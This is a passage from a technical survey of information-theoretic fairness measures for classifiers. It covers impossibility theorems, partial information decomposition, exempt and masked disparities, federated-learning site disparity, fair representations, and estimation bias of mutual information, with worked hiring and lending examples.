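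The remaining pair is equalized odds and predictive parity. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that only a perfect model can satisfy both when base rates differ. Let r be the fraction of people with a given prediction whose outcome is favourable. Predictive parity makes r the same in both groups, so its average over a group equals the group's base rate, b. Let m₁ be the average of r among people with a favourable outcome and m₀ the average among the others. Under equalized odds these are also the same in both groups, so b = bm₁ + (1−b)m₀ for each group. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

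b₁ − b₂ = (b₁ − b₂)(m₁ − m₀).

The difference m₁ − m₀ must therefore be 1. Since r lies between 0 and 1, this requires m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, so the prediction always reveals the outcome.

This last conflict was behind the dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS had labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan then proved that no imperfect score can have both properties when the groups reoffend at different rates. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) points out that their theorem doesn't require anyone to know the true outcomes. The conflict exists whatever they are, unless base rates are equal or prediction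 is perfect. Smola and Smola trace similar results to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s.

The results for both pairs involving equalized odds depend on the outcome being yes-or-no. Suppose 40% of applicants in group 1 are good at a job, 20% are middling and 40% are poor, while in group 2 the proportions are 20%, 60% and 20%. A firm that hires all the good applicants, half of the middling ones at random and none of the poor ones hires 50% of each group. Its decisions satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds, and they are still useful. The identity still holds, so the predictive parity gap equals I(A;Y).

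### The perfect-predictor objection

The perfect mortgage model satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity but fails statistical parity. The mutual information between its predictions and the group is exactly I(A;Y), because its predictions equal the outcomes. Hamman and Dutta note the common criticism that statistical parity counts a model as unfair even when all its predictions are correct. To satisfy statistical parity, the bank would have to reject people who would have repaid or accept people who would not, which would make its decisions less accurate. Equalized odds does not require these errors, since it allows any disparity that follows from the true outcomes.

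But a perfect predictor of a biased label reproduces the bias. Hertweck and Räz give the example of two groups that use drugs at the same rate, one of which the police search far more often. Suppose the groups are the same size, 20% of each use drugs, and the police arrest half of the users in group 1 and a tenth of those in group 2. A model that predicts arrests perfectly flags 10% of group 1 and 2% of group 2. Measured against arrests, its equalized odds and predictive parity gaps are both zero. Measured against drug use, its equalized odds gap is 0.029 bits, because it flags half of the users in group 1 and a tenth of those in group 2. Calculating that gap requires knowing who uses drugs, whereas I(A;Ŷ), which is 0.022 bits, can be calculated from the predictions and group membership alone.

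The strength of the objection therefore depends on how objective the label is. Bargh and colleagues consider repayment a reasonably objective outcome, since a borrower either pays on time or doesn't, but not past decisions about whom to hire. Even objective outcomes may reflect earlier injustice. Hertweck and Räz call I(A;Y) the legacy term because it describes conditions that exist before the model is used. Equalized odds allows predictions to differ between groups because outcomes do, which statistical parity forbids.

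### Improving several criteria at once

The impossibility results are about satisfying criteria exactly. Hertweck and Räz asked whether a model can reduce several gaps at the same time, even if it can't eliminate them. They started by using the chain rule to rewrite two of the gaps:

I(A;Y|Ŷ) = −I(Y;Ŷ) + I(Y;Ŷ|A) + I(A;Y)

I(A;Ŷ|Y) = −I(Y;Ŷ) + I(Y;Ŷ|A) + I(A;Ŷ).

Subtracting one equation from the other gives the identity above. They call I(Y;Ŷ) accuracy and I(Y;Ŷ|A) balance. Accuracy here measures information, not the share of correct predictions. For the mortgage model with equal selection rates, accuracy is 0.200 bits and balance is 0.220 bits, so the equalized odds gap is −0.200 + 0.220 + 0 = 0.020 bits.

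In these equations, the equalized odds gap contains I(A;Ŷ), so reducing either might reduce the other. The equalized odds gap also shares the accuracy and balance terms with the predictive parity gap, so these two gaps might move together. A more accurate model might reduce both gaps, but only if balance does not rise as much as accuracy.

They tested these ideas by training logistic regression models, a simple kind of classifier, with a penalty on one quantity at a time. They used three datasets:

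| Dataset | People | Outcome | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | Creditworthiness | Sex |
| ProPublica's COMPAS data | 6,167 | Rearrest within two years | Race |
| Adult | 30,162 | Income above $50,000 | Race |

They varied the penalty strength from 0 to 100 and ran five-fold cross-validation at each setting. For testing, they divided the three measures by H(A), H(A|Y) and H(A|Ŷ) respectively. Because H(A|Ŷ) depends on the model, a change in the normalised predictive parity gap can come partly from its denominator.

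| Penalty | Effect on I(A;Ŷ) | Effect on equalized odds gap | Effect on predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(A;Ŷ) | Fell | Fell | Not reported |
| Equalized odds gap | Fell | Fell; on Adult, only at low strengths | Mixed or worse |
| Predictive parity gap | Not reported | Fell only on German credit | Fell slightly; on Adult, only at low strengths |

Hertweck and Räz present these results as curves without a table of values, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size. Penalizing balance or inaccuracy did not reliably reduce either conditional gap. Their explanation is that ordinary training already increases accuracy, and that reducing balance lowers it too much.

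They conclude that statistical parity and equalized odds are "gradually compatible". This is correct, but it is less of an escape from the impossibility result than it may seem, because one way to reduce both gaps is to make the predictions less informative about everything, which in the extreme means selecting at random. The penalties on I(A;Ŷ) and the equalized odds gap both lowered accuracy by similar amounts, while the penalty on the predictive parity gap had little effect on accuracy. The identity also implies that if a penalty drives both I(A;Ŷ) and the equalized odds gap to zero, the predictive parity gap must end up at I(A;Y), a result missing from the table.

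Hertweck and Räz warn against treating a smaller gap as progress towards fairness. For example, someone who opposes cash bail may think a tool for deciding who gets bail is unjust even if it satisfies parity.

### The price of equalized odds

In *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, Xu (2026) examines how much information about the outcome a model can keep as its equalized odds gap shrinks. The frontier is the highest possible I(Ŷ;Y) for each gap size.

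A model's owner can reach intermediate points by choosing between two models at random and revealing which one made the prediction. Suppose the bank tosses a coin for each applicant to choose between the mortgage model with equal error rates and the one with equal selection rates. For an observer who sees the coin, the gap is the average of the two models' gaps, 0.010 bits, and the information about repayment is also the average, 0.148 bits. Xu proves that mixing at most two models can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, any point on the best possible frontier. The frontier is therefore concave, so each further reduction of the same size in the gap loses at least as much information about the outcome as the previous one.

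Xu also gives conditions under which a trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose that, among people with the same outcome, the features other than A are independent of the group, and that every group includes people with every outcome. Then a model can provide more information about the outcome than the best model that ignores A only if it has a positive equalized odds gap. The first condition is strong, because under it every model without access to A satisfies equalized odds. Real data will seldom meet it exactly.

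In practice, the amount of information lost by reducing the gap varies by dataset. In Xu's experiments on about 45,000 bank-marketing records, the loss rose steeply as the gap approached zero, and allowing a very small gap recovered nearly all of the lost information. On Adult and COMPAS, the loss stayed low throughout. The Adult results also resembled the theorem, in that a model without access to A had almost no gap, while one with access predicted income better but had a positive gap. On the CelebA face photographs, several methods seemed to satisfy equalized odds after scores were converted to decisions using a threshold, although the scores still depended on the group.

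### Partial information decomposition

The identity shows how the gaps add up but not where they overlap. A prediction and an outcome might reveal the same thing about a person's group, or different things, or something that becomes visible only when an observer sees both. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, divides I(A;Ŷ,Y) into four parts accordingly:

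- Uni(Ŷ) is unique information in the prediction, which the outcome lacks.
- Uni(Y) is unique information in the outcome, which the prediction lacks.
- Red is redundant information, which either one provides.
- Syn is synergistic information, which neither provides alone.

Hamman and Dutta express the fairness measures in these terms:

I(A;Ŷ) = Uni(Ŷ) + Red

I(A;Ŷ|Y) = Uni(Ŷ) + Syn

I(A;Y|Ŷ) = Uni(Y) + Syn.

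The disparity in the data itself is I(A;Y) = Uni(Y) + Red. A nonzero Uni(Ŷ) violates both statistical parity and equalized odds, and a nonzero Syn violates both equalized odds and predictive parity. A nonzero Red violates only statistical parity, and a nonzero Uni(Y) violates only predictive parity.

Four hiring examples, each with two groups of equal size, isolate one part at a time. In two of them, 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 are suitable. In the other two, half of each group is suitable.

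| The firm hires | Suitable people in groups 1 and 2 | Only nonzero part | I(A;Ŷ) | Equalized odds gap | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in group 1, nobody in group 2 | 50% and 50% | Uni(Ŷ), 1 bit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly the suitable people | 90% and 10% | Red, 0.53 bits | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Suitable people from group 1, unsuitable people from group 2 | 50% and 50% | Syn, 1 bit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
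| People at random | 90% and 10% | Uni(Y), 0.53 bits | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |

The first firm satisfies predictive parity despite deciding entirely by group, because half of the people it hires and half of those it rejects are suitable. The second is the perfect predictor again, and all of its disparity is redundant with the outcome. The third satisfies statistical parity but hires only unsuitable people from group 2.

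For the last example, Hamman and Dutta require only that the prediction be independent of the group. That isn't enough to rule out an equalized odds gap, since the mortgage model with equal selection rates meets this condition and still has a gap of 0.020 bits. The firm must also ignore suitability, so in the table it hires at random.

They then prove five theorems about when the measures agree:

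1. All three measures are zero if and only if the prediction and outcome together carry no information about the group.
2. If I(A;Y) is positive, the model violates statistical parity or predictive parity.
3. If statistical parity holds, the predictive parity gap is at least as large as the equalized odds gap, and they are equal when I(A;Y) is zero.
4. If predictive parity holds, I(A;Ŷ) is at least as large as the equalized odds gap, and again they are equal when I(A;Y) is zero.
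5. If equalized odds holds, I(A;Ŷ) and the predictive parity gap add up to I(A;Y), so one can fall only if the other rises.

All five follow from the chain rule without the decomposition, and deriving them this way makes the third and fourth more precise. Under statistical parity, for example, the predictive parity gap exceeds the equalized odds gap by exactly I(A;Y). In the mortgage model with equal selection rates, the gaps are 0.063 and 0.020, and their difference equals I(A;Y), which is 0.043. The decomposition adds a description of how much of a disparity two criteria have in common.

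Even a model that satisfied all three criteria would not be fair in every respect. Smola and Smola's main theorem is that a model can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate another, as long as the groups' data differ.

### The results on Adult

Hamman and Dutta trained a small neural network on the Adult data, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and penalised violations of one or more criteria. The first four columns of figures come from their paper, and the last is the sum of the two parts of the predictive parity gap.

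| Criteria penalised | Red | Uni(Ŷ) | Syn | Uni(Y) | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Predictive parity | 0.026 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.019 |
| Equalized odds | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| Equalized odds and predictive parity | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Statistical parity and predictive parity | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
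| Statistical parity and equalized odds | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| All three | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.037 |

Red and Uni(Y) add up to I(A;Y), which is 0.037 in every row, apart from rounding, because the data are the same throughout. Hamman and Dutta interpret the table as showing that penalties move a fixed amount of information between the statistical parity and predictive parity gaps.

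The three rows in which only Uni(Y) is nonzero may have a simpler explanation, which is that the model predicted a low income for everyone. Such predictions would carry no information, so Red, Uni(Ŷ) and Syn would be zero and Uni(Y) would equal I(A;Y). With a yes-or-no outcome and unequal base rates, predictions that satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds must be independent of the outcome, so these rows leave room for a slightly useful model only because the figures are rounded to three decimals.

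The predictive parity gap suggests the same thing. All three of these rows include a penalty on predictive parity, yet they have the largest predictive parity gap in the table. With that penalty alone the gap was 0.019, and adding a second penalty nearly doubled it. One would expect this if the combined penalties had stopped the network from predicting income. Accuracy figures would settle whether they had, but Hamman and Dutta report neither accuracy nor the results of a model without penalties. The table confirms the arithmetic of the identity, but it is weak evidence about the trade-offs in a useful model.

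### Rival definitions of unique information

The values of the four parts also depend on a choice of definition. There are four unknowns but only three independent equations, those for I(A;Ŷ), I(A;Y) and I(A;Ŷ,Y), so the parts are not determined until someone defines one of them. Hamman and Dutta use the definition that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in *Quantifying unique information* (2013):

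Uni(Ŷ) = min I_Q(A;Ŷ|Y),

where the minimum is over every joint distribution Q that preserves the relation between A and Ŷ and the relation between A and Y. Q may change how Ŷ and Y go together. The idea, as *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains it, is that someone who holds unique information should be able to prove it to someone who sees only the other variable. On this definition, the prediction has no unique information if adding random noise to the outcome could reproduce the prediction's relation to the group.

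This definition can classify discrimination as redundant information. Suppose that 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 are suitable, and that a firm ignores suitability and hires a random 55% of group 1 and 45% of group 2. The firm discriminates purely by group, but selecting 75% of suitable people and 25% of unsuitable ones would give the same two hiring rates, so Uni(Ŷ) is zero. The definition therefore classifies all of I(A;Ŷ), 0.007 bits, as redundant with suitability, although suitability played no part in the decisions. The equalized odds gap is also about 0.007 bits, and all of it counts as synergy. An auditor therefore can't infer from redundant information that the true outcome justifies a disparity.

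There are other definitions, including Kolchinsky's (2022) in *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition*, but none is generally accepted. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* that no definition can have all three of these natural properties: the parts are never negative, relabelling the variables does not change them, and they obey a chain rule for the variable being predicted. The chain rule would matter if A combined sex and race, because one might want to split the redundant information about the pair into a part for sex and a part for race within each sex, as one can with mutual information. A definition with the other two properties cannot always support that split.

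The choice of definition does not affect the five theorems and hardly affects most of the Adult table. If a measure is zero and neither of its parts can be negative, both parts must be zero, and the equations then determine the rest. The exception is the model with a penalty on predictive parity alone, for which I(A;Ŷ) is 0.033 and the equalized odds gap is 0.015. For this model, the equations and non-negativity allow any Uni(Ŷ) from 0 to 0.015, so the reported value of 0.007 depends on the definition chosen.

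## Disparities that are explained, masked or local to one site

I(A;Ŷ) depends only on group membership and the prediction. It can therefore be positive when a job requirement accounts for the whole disparity, and zero when a firm treats equally qualified people in opposite ways. The same is true of the parity gap and any other measure that is zero exactly when statistical parity holds, so these errors come from statistical parity rather than from mutual information. Conditioning on another variable changes the criterion, which corrects some of these errors but introduces new ones.

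### Disparities with an accepted reason

Suppose that 75% of group 1 and 25% of group 2 pass a software firm's coding test. The firm hires 70% of those who pass and 30% of those who fail, whatever their group. Its selection rates are then 60% and 40%, as in the original hiring example, and I(A;Ŷ) is again 0.029 bits. But among people with the same test result, both groups have the same chance of a job. If C stands for the result,

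I(A;Ŷ|C) = 0.

This condition is known as conditional statistical parity. It has the same form as equalized odds, with a legitimate ground for the decision in place of the true outcome. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) counts a ground as legitimate if ethics, the law or both can justify it. In *An Information-Theoretic Quantification of Discrimination with Exempt Features* (2020), Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues cite the US Equal Pay Act, which allows differences in pay that merit or seniority can explain. A fire department may likewise require recruits to lift a certain weight. But in Griggs v. Duke Power, the US Supreme Court rejected an employer's aptitude tests because they were not related to the job.

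In autumn 1973, Berkeley accepted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) gives figures for some of the departments, most of which accepted women at a higher rate than men. The overall gap arose because men and women applied to different departments. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), a study of European non-discrimination law, uses the case to illustrate conditional parity, since the apparent bias disappears after conditioning on department. This does not establish that department is an acceptable ground for the gap, because a university could satisfy conditional parity while giving the fewest places to the subjects that women prefer.

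The verdict depends heavily on the choice of C. If C includes every input to a deterministic model, I(A;Ŷ|C) is zero whatever the model does, because the inputs determine the prediction. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that a decision-maker could "game the system" by choosing convenient grounds, and recommends leaving the choice to domain or legal experts. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) uses simulated data to show how an estimate of the conditional mutual information between group and outcome changes with the features an analyst conditions on.

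A ground for a disparity can also be legitimate even when the available evidence for it is not. *BaBE* (Binkyte, Gorla and Palamidessi, 2023) gives the example of an employer who may want to judge skill but sees only a test score, which also depends on things like an applicant's economic circumstances. If the test understates the skill of group 2, conditioning on the score treats the disparity caused by the test's error as justified, along with any disparity caused by a real difference in skill.

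### Masked disparities

Suppose a firm tosses a fair coin. On heads it hires everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 2, and on tails it does the opposite. Each group has a selection rate of 50% on average, so I(A;Ŷ) = 0. But someone who knows how the coin landed can tell an applicant's group from the decision, so with groups of equal size

I(A;Ŷ|coin) = 1 bit.

Whether this is unfair to anyone depends on how often the firm tosses the coin. If it tosses it separately for each applicant, everyone has an even chance, and the procedure is an ordinary lottery. Any fair lottery can be described this way, by labelling every group 1 winner and group 2 loser "heads" and everyone else "tails". These labels behave like a fair coin that is independent of group, and given the labels, the lottery's results carry 1 bit about group. High conditional mutual information alone therefore does not show that anyone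 was treated unfairly.

If the firm tosses the coin once for a whole hiring round, each applicant still has an even chance beforehand, but the firm then rejects an entire group. The people in that group lose the job because of their group, even if the next round favours others like them. An auditor would find a parity gap of 100 percentage points in this round alone, but no gap after pooling many rounds.

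Masking is worse when it depends on a fact about the person, such as income. Dutta and colleagues imagine a company that shows an advertisement for expensive housing to white people with incomes above a threshold and to Black people with incomes below it. If half of each group is above the threshold, both groups see the advertisement equally often. But the Black people who could afford the housing never see it, and those who do see it have little use for it. The arithmetic is the same as for the coin, but here the harm falls on an identifiable group, high-income Black people, and does not even out over time.

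### Exempt and non-exempt disparity

*Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020), a longer paper by the same team, develops a measure that is meant to excuse disparities with an accepted reason and still detect masked ones. It uses the term "critical features" for those that provide an accepted reason. Exempt disparity is the part of the total disparity that the critical features can account for, and non-exempt disparity is the rest.

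The measure relies on a causal model of where the features come from. Each feature depends on A and on latent factors, U, such as ability, which are independent of A. The prediction is therefore a function of A and U. If changing A while holding U fixed never changes the prediction, the model satisfies a criterion known as counterfactual fairness. The total disparity is

I(A;Ŷ|U),

which is zero exactly when the model is counterfactually fair. Dutta and colleagues want a measure of non-exempt disparity to have six properties:

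1. It is zero if A has no causal influence on the prediction.
2. It is positive if the prediction has unique information about A that the critical features lack.
3. It is positive in the basic case of masking, where a latent factor decides which group the model favours and A itself is not a critical feature. But it is zero if the latent factors can be divided into two sets, U₁ and U₂, such that (A,U₁) and (Ŷ,U₂) are independent given the critical features.
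4. It equals the total disparity if no features are critical.
5. It never rises when more features become critical.
6. It is zero if all features are critical.

Their proposed measure is

M = min Uni((A,U₁):(Ŷ,U₂)|C),

where C now stands for all the critical features and the minimum is over every way of dividing the latent factors. Uni is the unique information, from partial information decomposition, that (Ŷ,U₂) has about (A,U₁) and C lacks. Including U₂ with the prediction lets the measure see through a mask. Putting the other factors in U₁ allows for influences that had already mixed with A inside the critical features.

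The table gives the results, in bits, for five of their hiring examples, in which the coding test is the only critical feature. The groups are the same size, and a fair test gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. A biased test adds a point for everyone in group 1.

| How the model scores applicants | Mutual information | Conditional on coding test | Unique information | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
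| Biased coding test plus fair aptitude test | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coding test plus biased aptitude test | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0.311 | 1 |
| True coding ability only, though the coding test is biased | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Favours high coding scores in one group and low ones in the other | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Biased coding test minus true ability | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The top two models produce scores with identical distributions in each group, so no measure based on A and Ŷ alone can distinguish them. The bias comes from the job requirement in the first model and from a test that the job does not require in the second. The proposed measure gives the second model a full bit because someone who also knew the applicant's abilities could work out the group exactly from the total.

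In the third example, conditional mutual information gives a false positive. The firm studies applicants' code and judges them on ability alone, so group has no influence on its decision. But among applicants who score 1 on the biased test, those in group 2 earned the point and those in group 1 received it as a bonus. The firm prefers those who earned it, so anyone who knows the test score can infer an applicant's group from the decision. Unique information avoids this error but misses the masked disparity in the fourth example.

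The last example is a problem for methods that trace causal paths and excuse any influence that passes through a critical feature. All of the group's influence passes through the coding test, but the model uses information about ability to remove everything from the test score except the group's influence. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) also uses causal paths. It splits the parity gap into direct, indirect and spurious effects, and allows business necessity to excuse some of them. By Dutta and colleagues' argument, excusing everything that passes through the test would wrongly excuse this model's disparity.

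More than one measure satisfies the six properties, and Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the properties do not specify how fast non-exempt disparity should grow. So half the value of M does not mean half the unfairness, and the same is true of mutual information.

### A test of the conditional measure

In their earlier paper, Dutta and colleagues trained a model to decide who sees an advertisement for an editorial job that requires good English. The sensitive attribute was whether someone was a native English speaker. In the simulated data, native speakers scored higher on average for writing and for browsing history. A third score, for living nearby, was unrelated to language. Only the writing score was critical. The labels came from past decisions that gave all three scores equal weight. The table shows the weights the model learned, relative to its threshold.

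| Penalty and its strength | Writing | Browsing | Living nearby | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 98.5% |
| Mutual information, 4 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 3.76 | 81.1% |
| Mutual information, 10 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 13.9 | 70.2% |
| Conditional on writing, 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.91 | 89.6% |
| Conditional on writing, 10 | 2.05 | 0.02 | 2.57 | 80.8% |

The penalty on mutual information moved the model towards parity by giving the score for living nearby so much weight that it outweighed both language-related scores. With the conditional penalty, the model instead dropped browsing history almost completely and relied more on writing. Accuracy is a harsh standard here because it counts any departure from the old, biased decisions as an error.

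The conditional penalty does not always help. In one simulation from *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, the labels were unbiased and a model without a penalty had almost no non-exempt disparity. The conditional measure still indicated some, and penalising it made the model much less accurate and slightly increased the true non-exempt disparity.

### What observed data cannot settle

Auditors can compute M only if they know the causal model, which they rarely do. Dutta and colleagues prove that no measure computed only from observed data can have all six properties. Their proof uses two situations that produce identical data but require different verdicts.

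Suppose an auditor finds that half of each group passed a coding test, and that a firm hired everyone in group 1 who passed and everyone in group 2 who failed. In one version, the test was accurate, so the firm rejected all the able people in group 2, which is a masked, non-exempt disparity. In the other version, a fault reversed the results of everyone in group 2. The firm's model corrected the fault, so the firm hired exactly the able people in both groups and gave no one an advantage because of their group. Group, test result and decision are the same in both versions, so any formula based only on them must give the same value. For example, I(A;Ŷ|C) is 1 bit in both.

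Data on how the recruits later performed could help distinguish the two versions, since those from group 2 would all do well in the second and badly in the first. But Dutta and colleagues leave the true outcome out of their measure because recorded outcomes may be biased.

Without a causal model, they recommend choosing an observed measure according to whether false alarms or missed disparities matter more. Unique information is always zero for a counterfactually fair model, but it misses masked disparity. Conditional mutual information detects masking by the critical features but gives some false alarms. An auditor who suspects that another feature is masking disparity can condition on that feature too. Unique information can also be zero when the accepted ground played no part in the decision, as in the example of the firm that ignored suitability.

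### Disparity overall and at each site

The same formulas apply when the extra variable is a site. In federated learning, several organisations, such as banks or hospitals, train a shared model without exchanging their data. Each can check fairness only among its own customers or patients. *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) calls I(A;Ŷ) the global disparity and I(A;Ŷ|S) the local disparity, where S is the site.

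Suppose a bank has two branches, each with 500 loan applicants, and approves everyone at the north branch and nobody at the south branch.

| | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|
| North branch | 450 of 450 | 50 of 50 |
| South branch | 0 of 50 | 0 of 450 |
| Whole bank | 450 of 500 (90%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |

Men and women have the same chance of approval within each branch, so the local disparity is zero. The global disparity is 0.53 bits because most of the men applied at the branch that approves everyone.

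Now suppose each branch has 250 men and 250 women, and that the north branch approves only men and the south branch only women.

| | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|
| North branch | 250 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
| South branch | 0 of 250 | 250 of 250 |
| Whole bank | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |

The global disparity is zero and the local disparity is 1 bit. The branch has the same role as the coin, except that it is not redrawn at random for each application. A woman who can only use the north branch has no chance of a loan, and the approval of other women in the south does not help her.

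Partial information decomposition works here as it did for equalized odds, with the site in place of the true outcome. Global disparity is the sum of the unique and redundant parts, and local disparity is the sum of the unique and synergistic parts. Hamman and Dutta call the synergistic part masked disparity. Unique disparity makes a model unfair both locally and globally, but a model that is fair at every site can still have redundant disparity, and one that is fair globally can still have masked disparity at the sites. Hamman and Dutta also state that local disparity is always below global disparity if and only if there is no masked disparity. For a given model, the two sums imply a weaker condition, that masked disparity must not exceed redundant disparity.

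The chain rule gives a useful limit on how far fair sites can add up to an unfair whole:

I(A;Ŷ) ≤ I(A;S) + I(A;Ŷ|S).

If every site satisfies parity, the last term is zero, and the global disparity cannot exceed I(A;S), the index of how segregated the sites are. In the first example, this limit is 0.53 bits, and the bank's disparity reaches it. If applicants were 60% men at one branch and 40% at the other, the limit would be 0.029 bits. The limit is zero when every site has the same mix of groups, so local parity then guarantees global parity.

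Local disparity weights each site by its size, so it can hide severe unfairness at a small site, just as mutual information can hide unfairness to a small group. If a branch with 1% of the applicants approved only men and every other branch were fair, the local disparity would be at most 0.01 bits.

Hamman and Dutta also calculate the highest accuracy possible under given limits on global and local disparity. In simulated data with mostly redundant disparity, a limit on global disparity reduced accuracy, but a limit on local disparity hardly did. With mostly masked disparity, the opposite happened. The calculation allows any relation between prediction, group, site and outcome, including perfect prediction, so a real model may be much less accurate. *FedFACT* (2025), which presents a later training method that can limit both kinds of disparity, also reports a trade-off with accuracy.

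Whether the global or the local disparity matters more depends on why the sites differ. If the north branch approves everyone because its applicants have safer finances, the branch is a proxy for an accepted criterion, and the global disparity may be exempt. If head office gives more money to the branch that men use, fairness within each branch does not justify the global disparity.

### Careful selection in one group, careless in the other

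Gupta and colleagues discuss two objections to parity from Hardt, Price and Srebro. One is the perfect-predictor objection, and the other is that a firm can satisfy parity by selecting qualified people from one group and an equal number of random people from the other.

Suppose two groups each have 500 applicants, of whom 250 are suitable. A firm hires all the suitable people in group 1 and 250 people at random from group 2, of whom about 125 are suitable. Both selection rates are 50%, so I(A;Ŷ) = 0. But a suitable person in group 2 is half as likely to be hired as one in group 1, and the equalized odds gap is 0.311 bits. This can happen without any intent to harm, because a model that has seen few examples from group 2 may be bad at judging its members.

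Gupta and colleagues reply that their approach "precludes bad faith solutions" of this kind. They limit I(A;Z), where Z is the representation of each person that the firm receives. If Z carries no information about group membership and the firm has no other source, it cannot tell who belongs to which group, so it cannot apply a strict standard to one group and draw lots in the other. This is an advantage over requiring I(A;Ŷ) = 0, which constrains the firm's decisions but not the information it has when making them.

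But the reply rules out only unequal rules, so Z can still be less accurate for one group. Suppose Z is a single mark, "strong" or "weak", which is correct for everyone in group 1 and random for everyone in group 2. Half of each group is marked strong, so I(A;Z) = 0. A firm that applies the same rule to everyone and hires all the applicants marked strong makes exactly the decisions that Hardt and colleagues object to, though the careless treatment is now by whoever produced the representation.

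Gupta and colleagues' training method gives some protection against this, because its objective also rewards information in Z about the true outcome within each group. But the reward is weighted by each group's share of the population, so for a yes-or-no outcome, a representation that is useless for a group making up 1% of people reduces the reward by at most 0.01 bits.

*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that, except in trivial cases, no representation can guarantee equalized odds for two different tasks while allowing accurate predictions for both. Whether predictions satisfy equalized odds depends on the true outcome, which changes with the task.

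Lechner and colleagues also prove that a representation cannot guarantee parity for every population. If both groups include people marked strong and people marked weak, another employer might attract only strong applicants from group 1 and only weak ones from group 2. Hiring on the mark would then produce a gap of 100 percentage points in hiring rates. They illustrate the problem with a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 and 37 applicants. The guarantee fails when the mix of people within a group changes, but it still holds if only the group sizes change, because independence means that Z has the same distribution in each group.

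*Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks* (2023) replies that an impossibility result about all potential tasks does not rule out a fair representation for a particular task. That is correct, but limiting fairness to one task gives up much of the original appeal of a representation, which was that an organisation could release it without knowing how others would use it.

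## Estimating mutual information from data

The examples so far have treated every probability as known. An auditor usually has only a sample of people and wants to know how the model would treat others like them. Even if the model is fair, the selection rates in a sample are almost never exactly equal, and any chance difference raises the estimated mutual information above zero, as a real disparity would.

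### The plug-in estimate and its bias

The simplest estimate replaces each probability in the formula with the fraction observed in the sample. If N people are in the sample, N_ay of them belong to group a and receive prediction y, and N_a and N_y are the totals for that group and that prediction, the plug-in estimate is

Î = Σ (N_ay/N) ln [N·N_ay / (N_a·N_y)] nats.

This estimate is too high on average. Mutual information cannot be negative, so when the true value is zero, chance can only push the estimate up. With k groups and m possible predictions, the average excess is about

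(k − 1)(m − 1)/(2N) nats.

The formula follows from the bias of entropy, which *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives. The observed fraction of people in a category with probability p has a variance of p(1−p)/N. The curve −p ln p bends downwards, with second derivative −1/p, so this scatter lowers its average by about (1−p)/(2N). Summed over K categories, the plug-in entropy is too low by (K−1)/(2N). Mutual information equals H(A) + H(Ŷ) − H(A,Ŷ), and the joint table has km cells, so its bias is

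[−(k−1) − (m−1) + (km−1)]/(2N) = (k−1)(m−1)/(2N).

With 1,000 applicants, two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the bias is 0.0007 bits, which is small compared with the 0.029 bits in the hiring example. With 50 subgroups, it rises to 49/2,000 nats, or 0.035 bits. A model with no disparity would then appear, on average, to have a larger one than the firm that hires 60% of one group and 40% of the other.

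Conditioning on the true outcome increases the bias. For a binary outcome, the estimated equalized odds gap has twice the bias of the statistical parity estimate, because it uses a separate table of predictions and groups for each outcome value. A model that satisfied both criteria would therefore seem further from equalized odds than from statistical parity.

The bias also matters for two groups when the limit on mutual information is very low. For example, a limit of 0.00007 bits guarantees a gap of at most 5 percentage points when one group makes up 1% of the population. If a fair model were tested on 10,000 people, its estimated mutual information would reach that limit on average through chance alone.

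### Testing for independence

A standard statistical test, the G-test of independence, uses the same quantity. Its statistic is

G = 2N·Î,

with Î in nats. If the model is fair and the sample is large enough, G follows approximately a chi-squared distribution with (k−1)(m−1) degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution is also (k−1)(m−1), which gives the bias formula again.

In the hiring example, G is 2,000 × 0.0201, or 40.3. With two groups, a fair firm would produce a G this high in about 2 of every 10 billion samples. If the same estimate of 0.029 bits came from 50 subgroups, G would still be 40.3, but a fair firm would exceed it in about 80% of samples. The estimate for 50 subgroups would have to reach about 0.05 bits to be significant at the usual 5% level.

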